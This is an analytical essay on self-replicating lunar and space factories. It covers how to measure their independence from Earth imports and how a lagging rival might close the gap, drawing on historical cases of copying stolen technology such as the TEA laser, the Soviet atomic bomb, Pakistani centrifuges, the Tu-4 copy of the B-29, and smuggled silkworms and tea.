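Closure is usually measured by mass, which can be badly misleading. In Metzger and colleagues' equipment list for the first lunar machines, a metal refinery weighs 1,038 kilograms and an excavator weighs 89, and each contains 19 kilograms of electronics. An industry that could make everything except electronics would have 98 percent closure by mass for the refinery and 79 percent for the excavator, but neither machine would work without the electronics.

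Counting parts gives a different answer, which depends on how finely the parts are divided. An electronics box is one part if it arrives sealed, but hundreds if someone lists every resistor. Similarly, the RepRap desktop printer's score depends on whether the count includes each nut and bolt. Its builders have to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, which they call vitamins. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery treats the RepRap as a step towards a universal constructor, a machine that could make any physical product, including itself.

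A factory has materials closure if it can get every element and chemical it needs from local soil and ice. The 1980 NASA team listed 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further process chemicals, and argued that a chemical section able to make all of them from lunar soil would be self-sufficient in materials. The factory must also make enough of each one, which Freitas (1981) discusses as quantitative closure. A factory that meets both requirements might still be unable to turn its pure silicon into microchips.

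A factory has energy closure if it makes enough power equipment to run itself and its copy. Whether a design achieves this can depend on the site. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of space settlements from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that extracting a kilogram of water takes about 3.2 kilowatt-hours where the soil is 5 percent ice and 9.9 where it is 1 percent. A design with power to spare at the icier site could run short at the other.

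Information closure covers instructions, software and the standards that keep measuring tools accurate. Turyshev counts help from experts on Earth as outside support if the system cannot work without it.

### Following each part back to the soil

To carry out the audit, an engineer starts with the finished machines and works backwards. For each part, the engineer asks which local machine makes it, what that machine uses up and which of its components wear out, then adds all of those to the list. The engineer stops tracing an item on reaching local soil, sunlight or an import.

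Even a simple part made on the Moon, such as a plain metal bracket, can depend on imports. Turyshev expects an early metal plant to need imported furnace linings, electrodes, additives and machine tools. Even if the bracket is 100 percent lunar by mass, production stops when the electrodes run out.

Turyshev works through a pilot plant in which this kind of dependence is substantial. The plant makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year and needs 122.8 tonnes of machinery and power hardware from Earth to start. After a three-year start-up period, it meets all local demand without imports of finished products. But it still imports 16.1 tonnes a year, made up of 10 tonnes of process inputs and 6.1 tonnes of support for the plant, including replacement power equipment. Over ten years, it reduces deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Turyshev chose the assumptions for a worked example, so the 16.1 tonnes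 only illustrates that a plant can meet all local demand and still depend on imports. A real plant could need much more or much less.

The same study gives a mathematical test for a whole network of products. Let *x* list how much of each product the factory makes in a year, and let *A* record how much of each product it consumes in making one unit of every other. The test is

x − Ax ≥ d

where *d* lists the output the factory must have left over, including replacements for worn-out machines. Suppose that making a tonne of steel uses up 0.3 tonnes of steel in worn tools. The factory then has to make about 1.43 tonnes to have one tonne left. If it used up 1.1 tonnes for every tonne it made, it could never get ahead, however large it grew. A vitamin part appears in this calculation as an item in *d* that no local process supplies. Passing the test would only show that the quantities balance,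 and somebody would still have to build processes that work as specified.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Metzger and colleagues plan to introduce electronics manufacturing gradually. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, come late because they are large and need clean buildings.

| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth | Target share of electronics made locally |
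|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complete machines | None |
| 2 | Crude resistors and capacitors, towards the end | Boxes of electronics | Not given |
| 3 | Circuit boards, casings and simple components | Chips | 90% |
| 4 | More of the same, while the industry builds lithography machines | Chips | 95% |
| 5 | Chips, less densely packed than Earth's | A small remainder | 99% |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing | 100% |

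Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5 percent, of the first 7.7-tonne set of equipment. If later sets keep that proportion, the third generation, which imports a tenth of its electronics, imports only about 0.5 percent of its total mass. It would then have 99.5 percent closure by mass even though it cannot make chips.

Getting rid of that half a percent takes a lot of equipment. The third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction machinery so that the fourth can put up dust-free laboratories, and the laboratories need another 10 tonnes of metal reinforcement. That is a lot for a plan whose slow version keeps the whole industry near 100 tonnes before growth takes off. The 1980 NASA team allowed about 7 tonnes of its 100-tonne seed for making microelectronics, but that figure came from a personal communication. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic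 Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016), the 1980 factory had only 80 percent closure, with a fifth of each copy's mass coming from Earth, and a fully closed version would have been heavier because it would have needed more kinds of manufacturing.

The problem is worse for small machines. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft that mines asteroids and prints its mechanical parts from metal powder mixed with a binder. It can copy 47 of its 70 kilograms. The other 23 kilograms, mainly computers, sensors, radios and solar cells, must come from Earth for every copy. Printers that can make solar cells or electronics weigh over 100 kilograms, so carrying one would more than double the probe's mass.

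Copying 70 percent of the mass also saves little, because most of the copied mass is mining and printing equipment that an ordinary probe doesn't carry. Borgue and Hein estimate that the same spacecraft would weigh 25 kilograms without this equipment, so sending a 23-kilogram kit instead of a complete ordinary probe saves only about two kilograms. They still expect the design to be worthwhile on missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

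The last parts on the list tend to be similar across designs. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) gives microprocessors and high-energy lasers as examples of parts that would be enormously hard to make from local resources. Both are light for what they do, so early on it is cheaper to ship them than to ship the equipment that makes them. Turyshev observes that cheap imports can delay when local manufacture pays for itself. A leader with low launch costs might therefore put off full closure for years.

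### How imports grow with the industry

If a fixed share of each copy's mass must come from Earth, imports double as often as the industry does. The table shows this for the leader's 100-tonne seed, which doubles every year, with 1 percent of each copy's mass imported.

| Year | Industry at end of year | Imports during the year | Total imports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
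| 4 | 1,600 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 512 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes |
| 20 | About 105 million tonnes | About 524,000 tonnes | About 1.05 million tonnes |

Metzger and colleagues assume that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles means launching about four to low Earth orbit, and the lowest launch price they mention is $1,500 a kilogram. At that price, the launches to orbit would cost about $3 billion in year ten, which a large state could afford, but about $3 trillion in year twenty. Earth's factories also might not be able to make the half a million tonnes of chips and bearings needed that year.

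Cutting the imported share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent postpones any given level of imports by only 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years in this example. Only full closure removes the limit, which is why Metzger and colleagues insist on making chips on the Moon even though chips weigh so little. If they miss the targets, they propose slowing the industry's growth to a rate that Earth can supply.

A limit on imports can help the follower even if both face the same one. Suppose the leader and a follower four years behind can each import at most 512 tonnes a year. The leader reaches this limit in year ten and then adds a steady 51,200 tonnes a year instead of doubling each year. The follower keeps doubling until year 14, when it has 102,400 tonnes and the leader has 307,200, so the lead has shrunk from 16-fold to 3-fold. The gap in tonnes stops growing that year, and by year 20 the lead is 1.5-fold.

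Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any nation that came second. In their plan, the industry has reached full closure and can grow until the limits of the solar system begin to constrain it. Before full closure, the lead lasts only if the leader can get more imported parts than the follower can.

If the leader could cut off all the follower's imports, the follower's growth would stop and its machines would gradually wear out. Turyshev's mix of settlement equipment loses about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a factory that could build nothing without imported parts would lose half its machines in about 14 years.

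### Buying the missing parts

The follower needs few imported parts at first. If imports are 1 percent of mass, its 100-tonne seed needs one tonne of them in the first year and 15 tonnes in the first four. Many companies sell common chips, sensors and bearings, so buying that much should take only months. But a single specialised valve could matter more than all the ordinary chips together, so the follower needs to know, for each import, how many suppliers are outside the leader's control and whether those suppliers depend on the leader for anything.

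Distance adds to the delay. A lunar factory can receive cargo at any time of year, but good launch opportunities to Mars come about every 26 months, so a follower there would have to order parts well ahead. If a follower bought its seed from the leader, the leader might also have deliberately made some parts irreplaceable.

### Using cruder parts

The follower can also redesign the factory to avoid needing the difficult part, though this usually adds weight. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* assumes that space colonies will import turbines for their power stations, but notes that Stirling engines, which run on the expansion and contraction of a sealed gas, are much simpler to make. A 10-megawatt nuclear station would weigh about 110 tonnes with a turbine and 210 tonnes with a Stirling engine. Borgue and Hein make the opposite trade-off with their printer,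 choosing a 5-kilogram machine that uses 50 watts over a laser model that weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws a kilowatt.

Ellery has taken this approach furthest. One of his presentations matches each job in a factory to a material that lunar industry could supply, such as cast iron for parts under compression, glass for insulation, and nickel, tungsten and fused silica for vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes control electric current, as the transistors that replaced them do, but are much larger. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that it is feasible to make tubes there, but not transistors. Because an ordinary computer processor built from tubes would be huge, the paper proposes circuits that work as neural networks, made by a 3D printer that reads its instructions from magnetic memory.

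This contradicts the plan to make chips on the Moon by the fifth generation. Neither side has tested its approach on the Moon, and a follower that chose the wrong one would waste years. Tubes don't require extremely pure silicon or lithography. However, the factory also needs software that can see, plan and handle faults, and it is unclear how much of that a tube-based machine could run. If people or computers on Earth had to do that work, the factory would no longer need imported chips but would depend on instructions from Earth.

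In place of solar cells, Ellery's *Power on the Moon using ISRU* proposes lenses that focus sunlight onto vacuum tubes, which turn the heat directly into electricity. Ellery says this can be highly efficient, but *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* puts the usual efficiency of such converters at 5 to 10 percent. If that range is right, the follower would need to build many more lenses for the same power.

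The laboratory evidence covers earlier steps. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. Wire and printed motors would replace many heavy imports. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) calls the motors the key to a self-replicating machine. But a factory that could make both wire and motors would still need something to control the motors.

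*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations (2023)* proposes even older methods, from the 18th and 19th centuries. The asteroid supplies 95 to 99 percent of the machines' material, and the machines use mechanical controls for repetitive work because these are much easier to make than semiconductors. Such controls seem more plausible for hauling rock than for assembling a chemical plant.

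Using cruder parts also slows growth, but it is much better than waiting for parts that never arrive. If substitutes add 25 percent to the mass of each copy and the factory's output stays the same, a one-year doubling time becomes 15 months.

### Building up a stockpile

A follower can buy and store imported parts before it lands its seed, and this need not delay the landing. The asteroid plan does this by sending enough vitamins for 3,000 machines, with a claimed closure of 100 percent until they run out. If one machine became two, then four, and so on, the supply would last for 11 doublings and run out during the twelfth. Each further doubling would require a stockpile about twice as large.

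Maintenance needs are easier to cover because they grow only when the industry does. Turyshev considers 20 identical units that each last 30 years on average and must go five years without deliveries. With eight spares, the chance of running short is less than 1 percent. If local workshops could repair a failed unit in about five weeks, one spare would be enough. Both results depend on the units failing independently, so a shared design fault could use up the spares much sooner.

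The table sets out the follower's choices for four kinds of part. The times for buying are rough judgements.

| Missing part | Buying it elsewhere | Replacing it | Stockpiling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips | Months for common types, possibly never for restricted ones | Vacuum tubes, if they prove adequate, or simple local chips after 4 to 20 years | Practical, because chips are light |
| Turbines | A year or more for a special design | Stirling engines, with a power station about twice as heavy | Expensive, because turbines are heavy |
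| Solar cells | Months | Lenses and heat-converting tubes, with disputed efficiency | Practical for the first few doublings |
| Electrodes, seals and catalysts | Months if several suppliers exist | A different chemical process, which probably takes years to develop | Limited by how quickly the factory uses them and how well they keep |

The range for local chips comes from the lunar bootstrapping plan, which moves from importing chips to making them over two generations. Each generation lasts two years in the standard case and up to ten with slow printers. A stockpile could easily cover the four-year wait, since four doublings at 1 percent use 15 tonnes. Twenty doublings would use more than a million tonnes, so a follower facing a 20-year wait would need a reliable supplier or much slower growth.

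## Judging what stolen designs are worth

A follower that has a supply of parts still has to know how to turn them into a working seed. Stealing the leader's design files would be an easy way to find out, since the description of a whole seed factory could fit on a memory card. The value of the files depends on how much they would shorten the follower's delay, which depends on how much of the leader's knowledge they contain.

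A thief can copy explicit knowledge, which people have put into words, drawings or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach somebody else to ride.

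### What written instructions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how one such skill spread between laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after keeping it classified for two years. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. He met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Twice, a laboratory tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but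 had never built the laser, and failed.

In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of knowledge that a diagram leaves out. The laser's circuit diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the top electrode. Someone who has only the diagram will naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The connecting wire is then too long, which slows the pulse of current and stops the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

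Written instructions can also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. A British laboratory could not machine them that accurately and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful.

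A spy would have had some advantages over these laboratories. Scientists often left details out of their articles on purpose, and a spy could have found some of them in the Canadians' notebooks. A strong laboratory could also manage without much help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser.

In a second case, reproducing a measurement took about 20 years. Physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, keep going for an extraordinarily long time. The quality factor, or Q, measures this, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. The Russians had measured values of up to 400 million, but nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a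 team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Russian physicist in their own laboratory for a week, but still could not reproduce the result. The physicist returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million.

Collins divides the knowledge that people pass on through personal contact into five kinds. The right-hand column of the table is a rough judgement of how each kind applies to theft.

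| Kind of knowledge | Example | Would stolen files supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| People withhold it, or journals have no room for it | Practice runs need only a moderate vacuum, which halves the pumping time | Probably, if they include laboratory notebooks |
| The two sides pay attention to different things | The thread holding the crystal should be very short | Perhaps, but the reader may overlook it |
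| It is easier to show than to describe | How much grease to put on the thread | Partly, if they include good video |
| The expert does not realise that it matters | A habit that a visitor picks up without noticing | Only by accident |
| Nobody can explain how they do it | Speaking one's native language correctly | No |

Some of the missing knowledge was already in a book by the Russian team. It included a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. The book also mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it did not give an amount. The visiting physicist sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

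Tacit knowledge explains only part of the 20-year delay. Western scientists also doubted the Russian result, and Cold War politics kept the two sides apart. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire instead of silk thread. A follower might similarly find its own way to do something the leader's files do not explain.

### How much bomb designers keep in their heads

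In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) ask whether nuclear weapons, a much larger technology, also depend on unwritten skill. They draw on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff, and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

At Los Alamos, the physics turned out to be easier than the engineering. The idea of the bomb was essentially in place by early 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague not to bother joining because the rest would be easy. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reports that the first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated,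 such as designing a gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another fast enough and still fit in a bomber.

The weapons designers insisted that computer programs had not replaced their judgement, although some programs ran to a million lines. Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. This is probably the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because experts have an interest in believing they are hard to replace.

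The Lawrence Livermore laboratory looks like better evidence, although its staff were trying out new designs and materials rather than copying. The United States founded it in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. Its staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the bomb. They might have done better by copying an existing design.

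MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons not to exaggerate the effect. People in later programmes know roughly how hard the job is, they can draw on skills from related industries, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude weapon. All three reasons could apply to replicators, particularly the last, since even a crude seed can grow.

### What Soviet spies delivered

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a country copying a strategic technology from stolen documents. Soviet intelligence knew about Western atomic research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a package to a courier in Santa Fe, who took it to a Soviet intelligence officer in New York. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, the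 design the United States tested in July and used on Nagasaki in August.

The package described the part of the work that the Americans would keep secret. The Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published later in 1945, outlined how to produce the nuclear material and how a gun-type bomb works. It left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for plutonium until July 1944, when it dropped the plan because plutonium from reactors would have started reacting too early. With Fuchs's description, Soviet designers could go straight to implosion and avoid a mistake that had delayed the Americans by more than a year.

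The Soviets still had to make the plutonium, which meant building an entire nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated. They also had to develop the technical skills behind the design themselves. Stalin gave the project top priority, and Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the American original.

The documents may still have been useful. Judging how much time they saved requires knowing how long a Soviet programme without spies would have taken, which nobody can observe. The answer depends largely on which part of the work was slowest. If a finished design would have had to wait for plutonium, the drawings of the bomb may have saved very little time. If the design was holding up the project, avoiding the plutonium gun alone could have saved about a year.

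Britain also tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Several of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, but a 1946 American law cut off further information. Even with this first-hand experience, the British could not skip the practical work, and their effort also took longer than the original project. Their design was noticeably different, partly because they feared that a bomb assembled in flight, like the American one, might arm itself.

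### Centrifuges with and without stolen designs

Pakistan copied a technology that is easier to divide into separate machines. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, so the lighter kind needed for a bomb can be collected. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s. Pakistan used them as a basis for its own enrichment programme. Because Khan also brought experience from the industry, the case cannot show what the designs would have been worth alone.

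Dennis, citing news reports, says that China also gave Pakistan plans for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anybody there could have used it.

A country may not need to steal centrifuge technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 of them had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many developing countries could arguably match today. MIT News reports that he also found that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the past programmes. In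 his view, access to technology stopped being a serious constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because countries had become more capable while the technology for making nuclear weapons had not advanced.

If Kemp's argument holds for replicators, a stolen design would lose value as ordinary industry on Earth improved. A follower with good robots, 3D printers and chemical plants of its own might work out an old design almost as quickly as it could make sense of the stolen files. But a centrifuge plant repeats one kind of machine many times, whereas a seed factory contains many different machines that have to supply each other. Kemp's evidence is therefore a better guide to whether a follower could build the individual machines than to whether it could get them to supply each other.

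### How much espionage and translation helped whole economies

The best measurement of what industrial secrets are worth comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matched reports from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with changes in total factor productivity in the sectors the reports concerned. Total factor productivity is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The paper estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, gives an earlier estimate that the average gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger.

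This gain was useful, but it did not bring East Germany level with the West. It would be worth more in an industry that copies itself. Suppose that a follower's factories double every 15 months without stolen information, the leader's double every 12, and spying raises the follower's productivity by the same proportion as in East Germany. If the follower's doubling time shortens proportionally, it falls to 13 months. Over ten years, the leader's lead would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 instead of four. Nobody knows whether productivity gains would shorten doubling times so directly, but the example shows that continued spying could matter even if each report helped only slightly.

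Most of the East German gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The gain was also larger in sectors already close to the West German level, presumably because they had the equipment and staff to use what the spies sent. A follower that has never refined metal from lunar soil, for example, should expect less from the leader's refinery drawings than one with a working prototype.

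Late-nineteenth-century Japan makes written knowledge look much more powerful. Under the Meiji government, which took power in 1868, Japan went from exporting mainly unprocessed goods to mainly manufactures in under fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) argues that a country could absorb the technologies of the Industrial Revolution only if its people could read about them in their own language. Japan was unusual because its government quickly had vast amounts of technical knowledge translated into Japanese.

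An earlier version of the study by Juhász and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the Japanese industries that could benefit most from Western technical knowledge than in others, but only after Japan had as much technical knowledge available in Japanese as Germany had in German in 1870. Countries and colonies without such technical writing showed no similar pattern. Meiji Japan was changing in many other ways at the same time, but most general reforms would not obviously have favoured these industries, or favoured them only after the translations.

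These findings are compatible with Collins's. The machines of the Industrial Revolution were decades old by then, and engineers had had time to learn which details mattered and put them in manuals. The TEA laser was so new that the laboratories that had built one did not fully understand why it worked. A stolen design for the leader's first seed would be more like the laser, and one for its tenth version might be more like a Victorian textbook. But the leader's industry would keep doubling while the latecomer waited for the better design.

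### Questions to ask of a stolen replicator design

A follower should judge stolen files by how much of the manufacturing process they record. Drawings of a finished furnace give its size and materials, but the follower also needs to know how hot to run it, how accurate each part must be, which faults appear first and how the leader fixed them. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to persevere. The Glasgow team said the main thing they learned from their Russian visitor was patience. The leader's test records could be just as useful, because a follower whose production line had failed fifty times could see whether the leader's had failed two hundred times before it worked.

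These test records can be worth more than the drawings. Suppose a follower working alone needs four years to design its seed, while arranging rockets, power and a supply of chips takes five years in parallel. It then needs three years to make the production loops work, so the whole programme takes eight years. Stolen drawings would save no time, because the follower would still be waiting for its rockets, power and chips. Test records that cut the final stage from three years to one would save two years. If the leader's advantage doubles every year, that would cut it to a quarter of its size. If the follower already had the rockets, power and chips, the drawings would save four years and cut the lead to a sixteenth.

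The follower's existing industries matter for the same reason. A country that already makes electric motors, vacuum furnaces and mining robots has people who can recognise a misleading drawing or fill in a missing step. They can also tell which tolerances are essential and which are unnecessary, as with the precisely machined electrodes that a banister rail could replace. A follower without these industries would have to build them or hire the expertise before the stolen files were much use.

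There are good reasons to think that a factory run by machines leaves less knowledge unwritten. A robot cannot follow a hint or copy a colleague's habit unless somebody has programmed or trained it to, so more of the process has to exist as software, which a thief can copy. A similar change happened in biology with the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Dennis describes how it at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Collins similarly expects "turnkey" methods to replace some of the skill in difficult experiments.

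A replicator with full closure of information could build a working copy with no help from Earth, so everything needed for the job would have to be somewhere in its design files, software or hardware. The files alone may still be incomplete, because some of the knowledge may be in a well-adjusted casting machine, a set of reference gauges or a trained AI system. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser, but could not get it to work or find out why it failed, and gave up. Iraq bought much of the equipment for its nuclear programme in the 1980s and still needed time to learn to operate it.

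Early seed factories will also probably need people to handle unusual faults, and those people may not record every repair. The more often the leader's engineers have to step in, the less a thief can learn from the software.

Even a complete set of files for a self-copying factory would only describe how a working seed factory makes another one, and the follower has no seed factory. It would have to build its first one in ordinary workshops on Earth, with different tools and perhaps different materials. For that it would need the leader's records of building its own first seed, and those records may be older, less tidy and stored somewhere else.

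## Judging what a stolen working machine is worth

A follower that captured a working seed factory could skip the difficult job of building its first one from drawings. A captured aircraft shows engineers what to build, but they still need factories to build it, whereas a replicator with full closure can make the next one itself. One stolen unit could therefore replace the industrial base that the follower lacks, leaving delay as its remaining handicap.

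If the follower in the running example captured a 100-tonne seed in year four and started it at once, it would face the same 16-fold lead. If it could only copy the seed, not run it, the lead would be much larger. The Soviet copy of an American bomber gives an idea of how much larger.

### Copying the B-29 bomber

In 1945 the Soviet Union had as many as 15,000 operational military aircraft but almost no long-range bombers. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* cites an estimate of 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. The United States had refused to supply its most advanced bomber, the B-29 Superfortress. Starting in July 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets and a fourth crashed nearby, and the Soviet Union kept the aircraft.

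Soviet test pilots learned to fly the B-29 using an English dictionary and the manuals they found on board. The navy's commander reported to Moscow that the bomber's light alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and electronics were beyond the reach of Soviet industry. In June 1945 the government ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane anyway. His team took one bomber apart, kept another as a reference and used the third for flight tests. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen turned the results into 40,000 drawings. More than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations took part.

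Stalin wanted an exact copy because he expected any change to one part to force changes in others. But the Americans designed the B-29 in inches, and Soviet factories worked in metric sizes. The standard aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, which Soviet plants could not produce. Tupolev instead used sheets 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick. For each aluminium part, engineers had to work out whether a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet piece would be strong enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The finished aircraft, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1 percent more than the original.

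The materials caused as much trouble as the dimensions. Chemists had to work out what each part was made of, and the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult. According to a Russian history of the aircraft industry, *История отечественной авиапромышленности*, the government assigned the institute for aviation materials to study every structural material in the B-29 and order the unfamiliar ones from Soviet factories. It assigned the engines, aerodynamics and onboard equipment to other institutes. The main factory, in Kazan, dropped all its previous work and set up three new workshops. Thousands of its workers had to learn new skills and worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

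The Soviets did not copy everything, and the original order allowed Soviet engines and guns, and a better American radio than the one in the captured bombers. The engine exemption probably saved a great deal of time, because Soviet factories had been building engines under licence from Wright, which made the B-29's engines, and a suitable Soviet engine was available. Nobody in the country could make the oversized tyres, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West.

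| Milestone | Date | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government orders the copy | June 1945 | |
| Deadline for the first aircraft to start tests | June 1946 | 1 year |
| First aircraft leaves the factory | February 1947 | 1 year 8 months |
| First flight | May 1947 | 1 year 11 months |
| Bomber becomes fully operational | Mid-1949 | About 4 years |

The Tu-4's reputation as a two-year copy is about right for the first few aircraft. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* describes one year of design followed by one of production. But the bomber entered service only in 1948 and was not fully operational until mid-1949, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*. Archive figures published by Nuclear Companion show 17 aircraft built in 1948, 161 in 1949 and 421 in 1951. The archive figures total 1,296 aircraft by 1953, well above the usual total of 847, so the exact output is uncertain, but both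 totals fit a slow start followed by mass production.

Early Tu-4s suffered from overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. Some of these faults came from the original design, since the B-29 had gone to war with engines that caught fire. The Tu-4 also became outdated quickly. By the time the Soviet Union had hundreds of them, American B-29s were being lost over Korea and both sides were moving to jets.

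It is hard to say how much time the captured bombers saved. Tupolev had been designing a similar aircraft, which he thought could outperform the B-29, but Stalin cancelled it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that design was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. The Soviets may not have relied on the captured aircraft alone, as FAS's *Tu-4 BULL* lists a defector's claim that they already had some of the B-29's blueprints in 1943. Copying the B-29 did force hundreds of suppliers to master new materials and electronics, which helped with later Soviet aircraft.

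The four years to full operation are the relevant figure for a follower with a captured seed, because a seed is of little use until all its parts work reliably. A follower that captured a seed in year four and needed four more years to copy it would start doubling in year eight, when the leader was 256 times as large. If it could put the captured seed itself to work, it would start doubling in year four, when the leader was 16 times as large. On these assumptions, a captured machine that can copy itself is worth four more doublings than one that only shows how it was made.

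### Silkworms, tea, rubber and maize

People have long stolen plants and animals, which copy themselves. These thefts should be the best guide to how quickly a stolen replicator would benefit the thief, and most took decades to do so.

Byzantine weavers had worked with silk since about the fourth century, but the raw silk came from the east, and Persia controlled much of the trade. In the mid-sixth century two monks, with the emperor Justinian's support, smuggled silkworm eggs into the empire from Central Asia. Another Byzantine account credits a Persian traveller. The tiny eggs were easy to hide. The empire also needed mulberry leaves as feed, and people who knew how to hatch the eggs, raise the worms and unwind the cocoons. It already had weavers and customers, so the eggs supplied the one missing stage of production.

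No record shows exactly when home-grown silk became plentiful. In 568, about fifteen years after the smuggling, the Turks who had conquered part of Central Asia sent an embassy to Constantinople offering to sell silk directly, and the emperor accepted. Imported silk was evidently still worth having, and the overland trade lost importance only gradually.

Tea shows how much a stolen organism can depend on skilled people. In 1848 the East India Company sent the Scottish plant collector Robert Fortune to China for tea plants. He shipped thousands of seedlings to India in sealed glass cases, but most of the first batch died. He had more success sowing seeds in soil inside the cases, where they sprouted on the voyage. He also recruited experienced Chinese tea makers, because fresh leaves must be carefully rolled and dried before they can be sold as tea.

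The Chinese plants did well in the cool hills around Darjeeling but poorly in the hot lowlands of Assam, where planters came to prefer a local variety that already grew wild. Tea from Assam had reached London by 1839, before Fortune set out. The theft therefore explains less of India's success than the popular story suggests, and the imported skill may have been worth more than the imported plants. India overtook China as Britain's main supplier only in the late 1880s.

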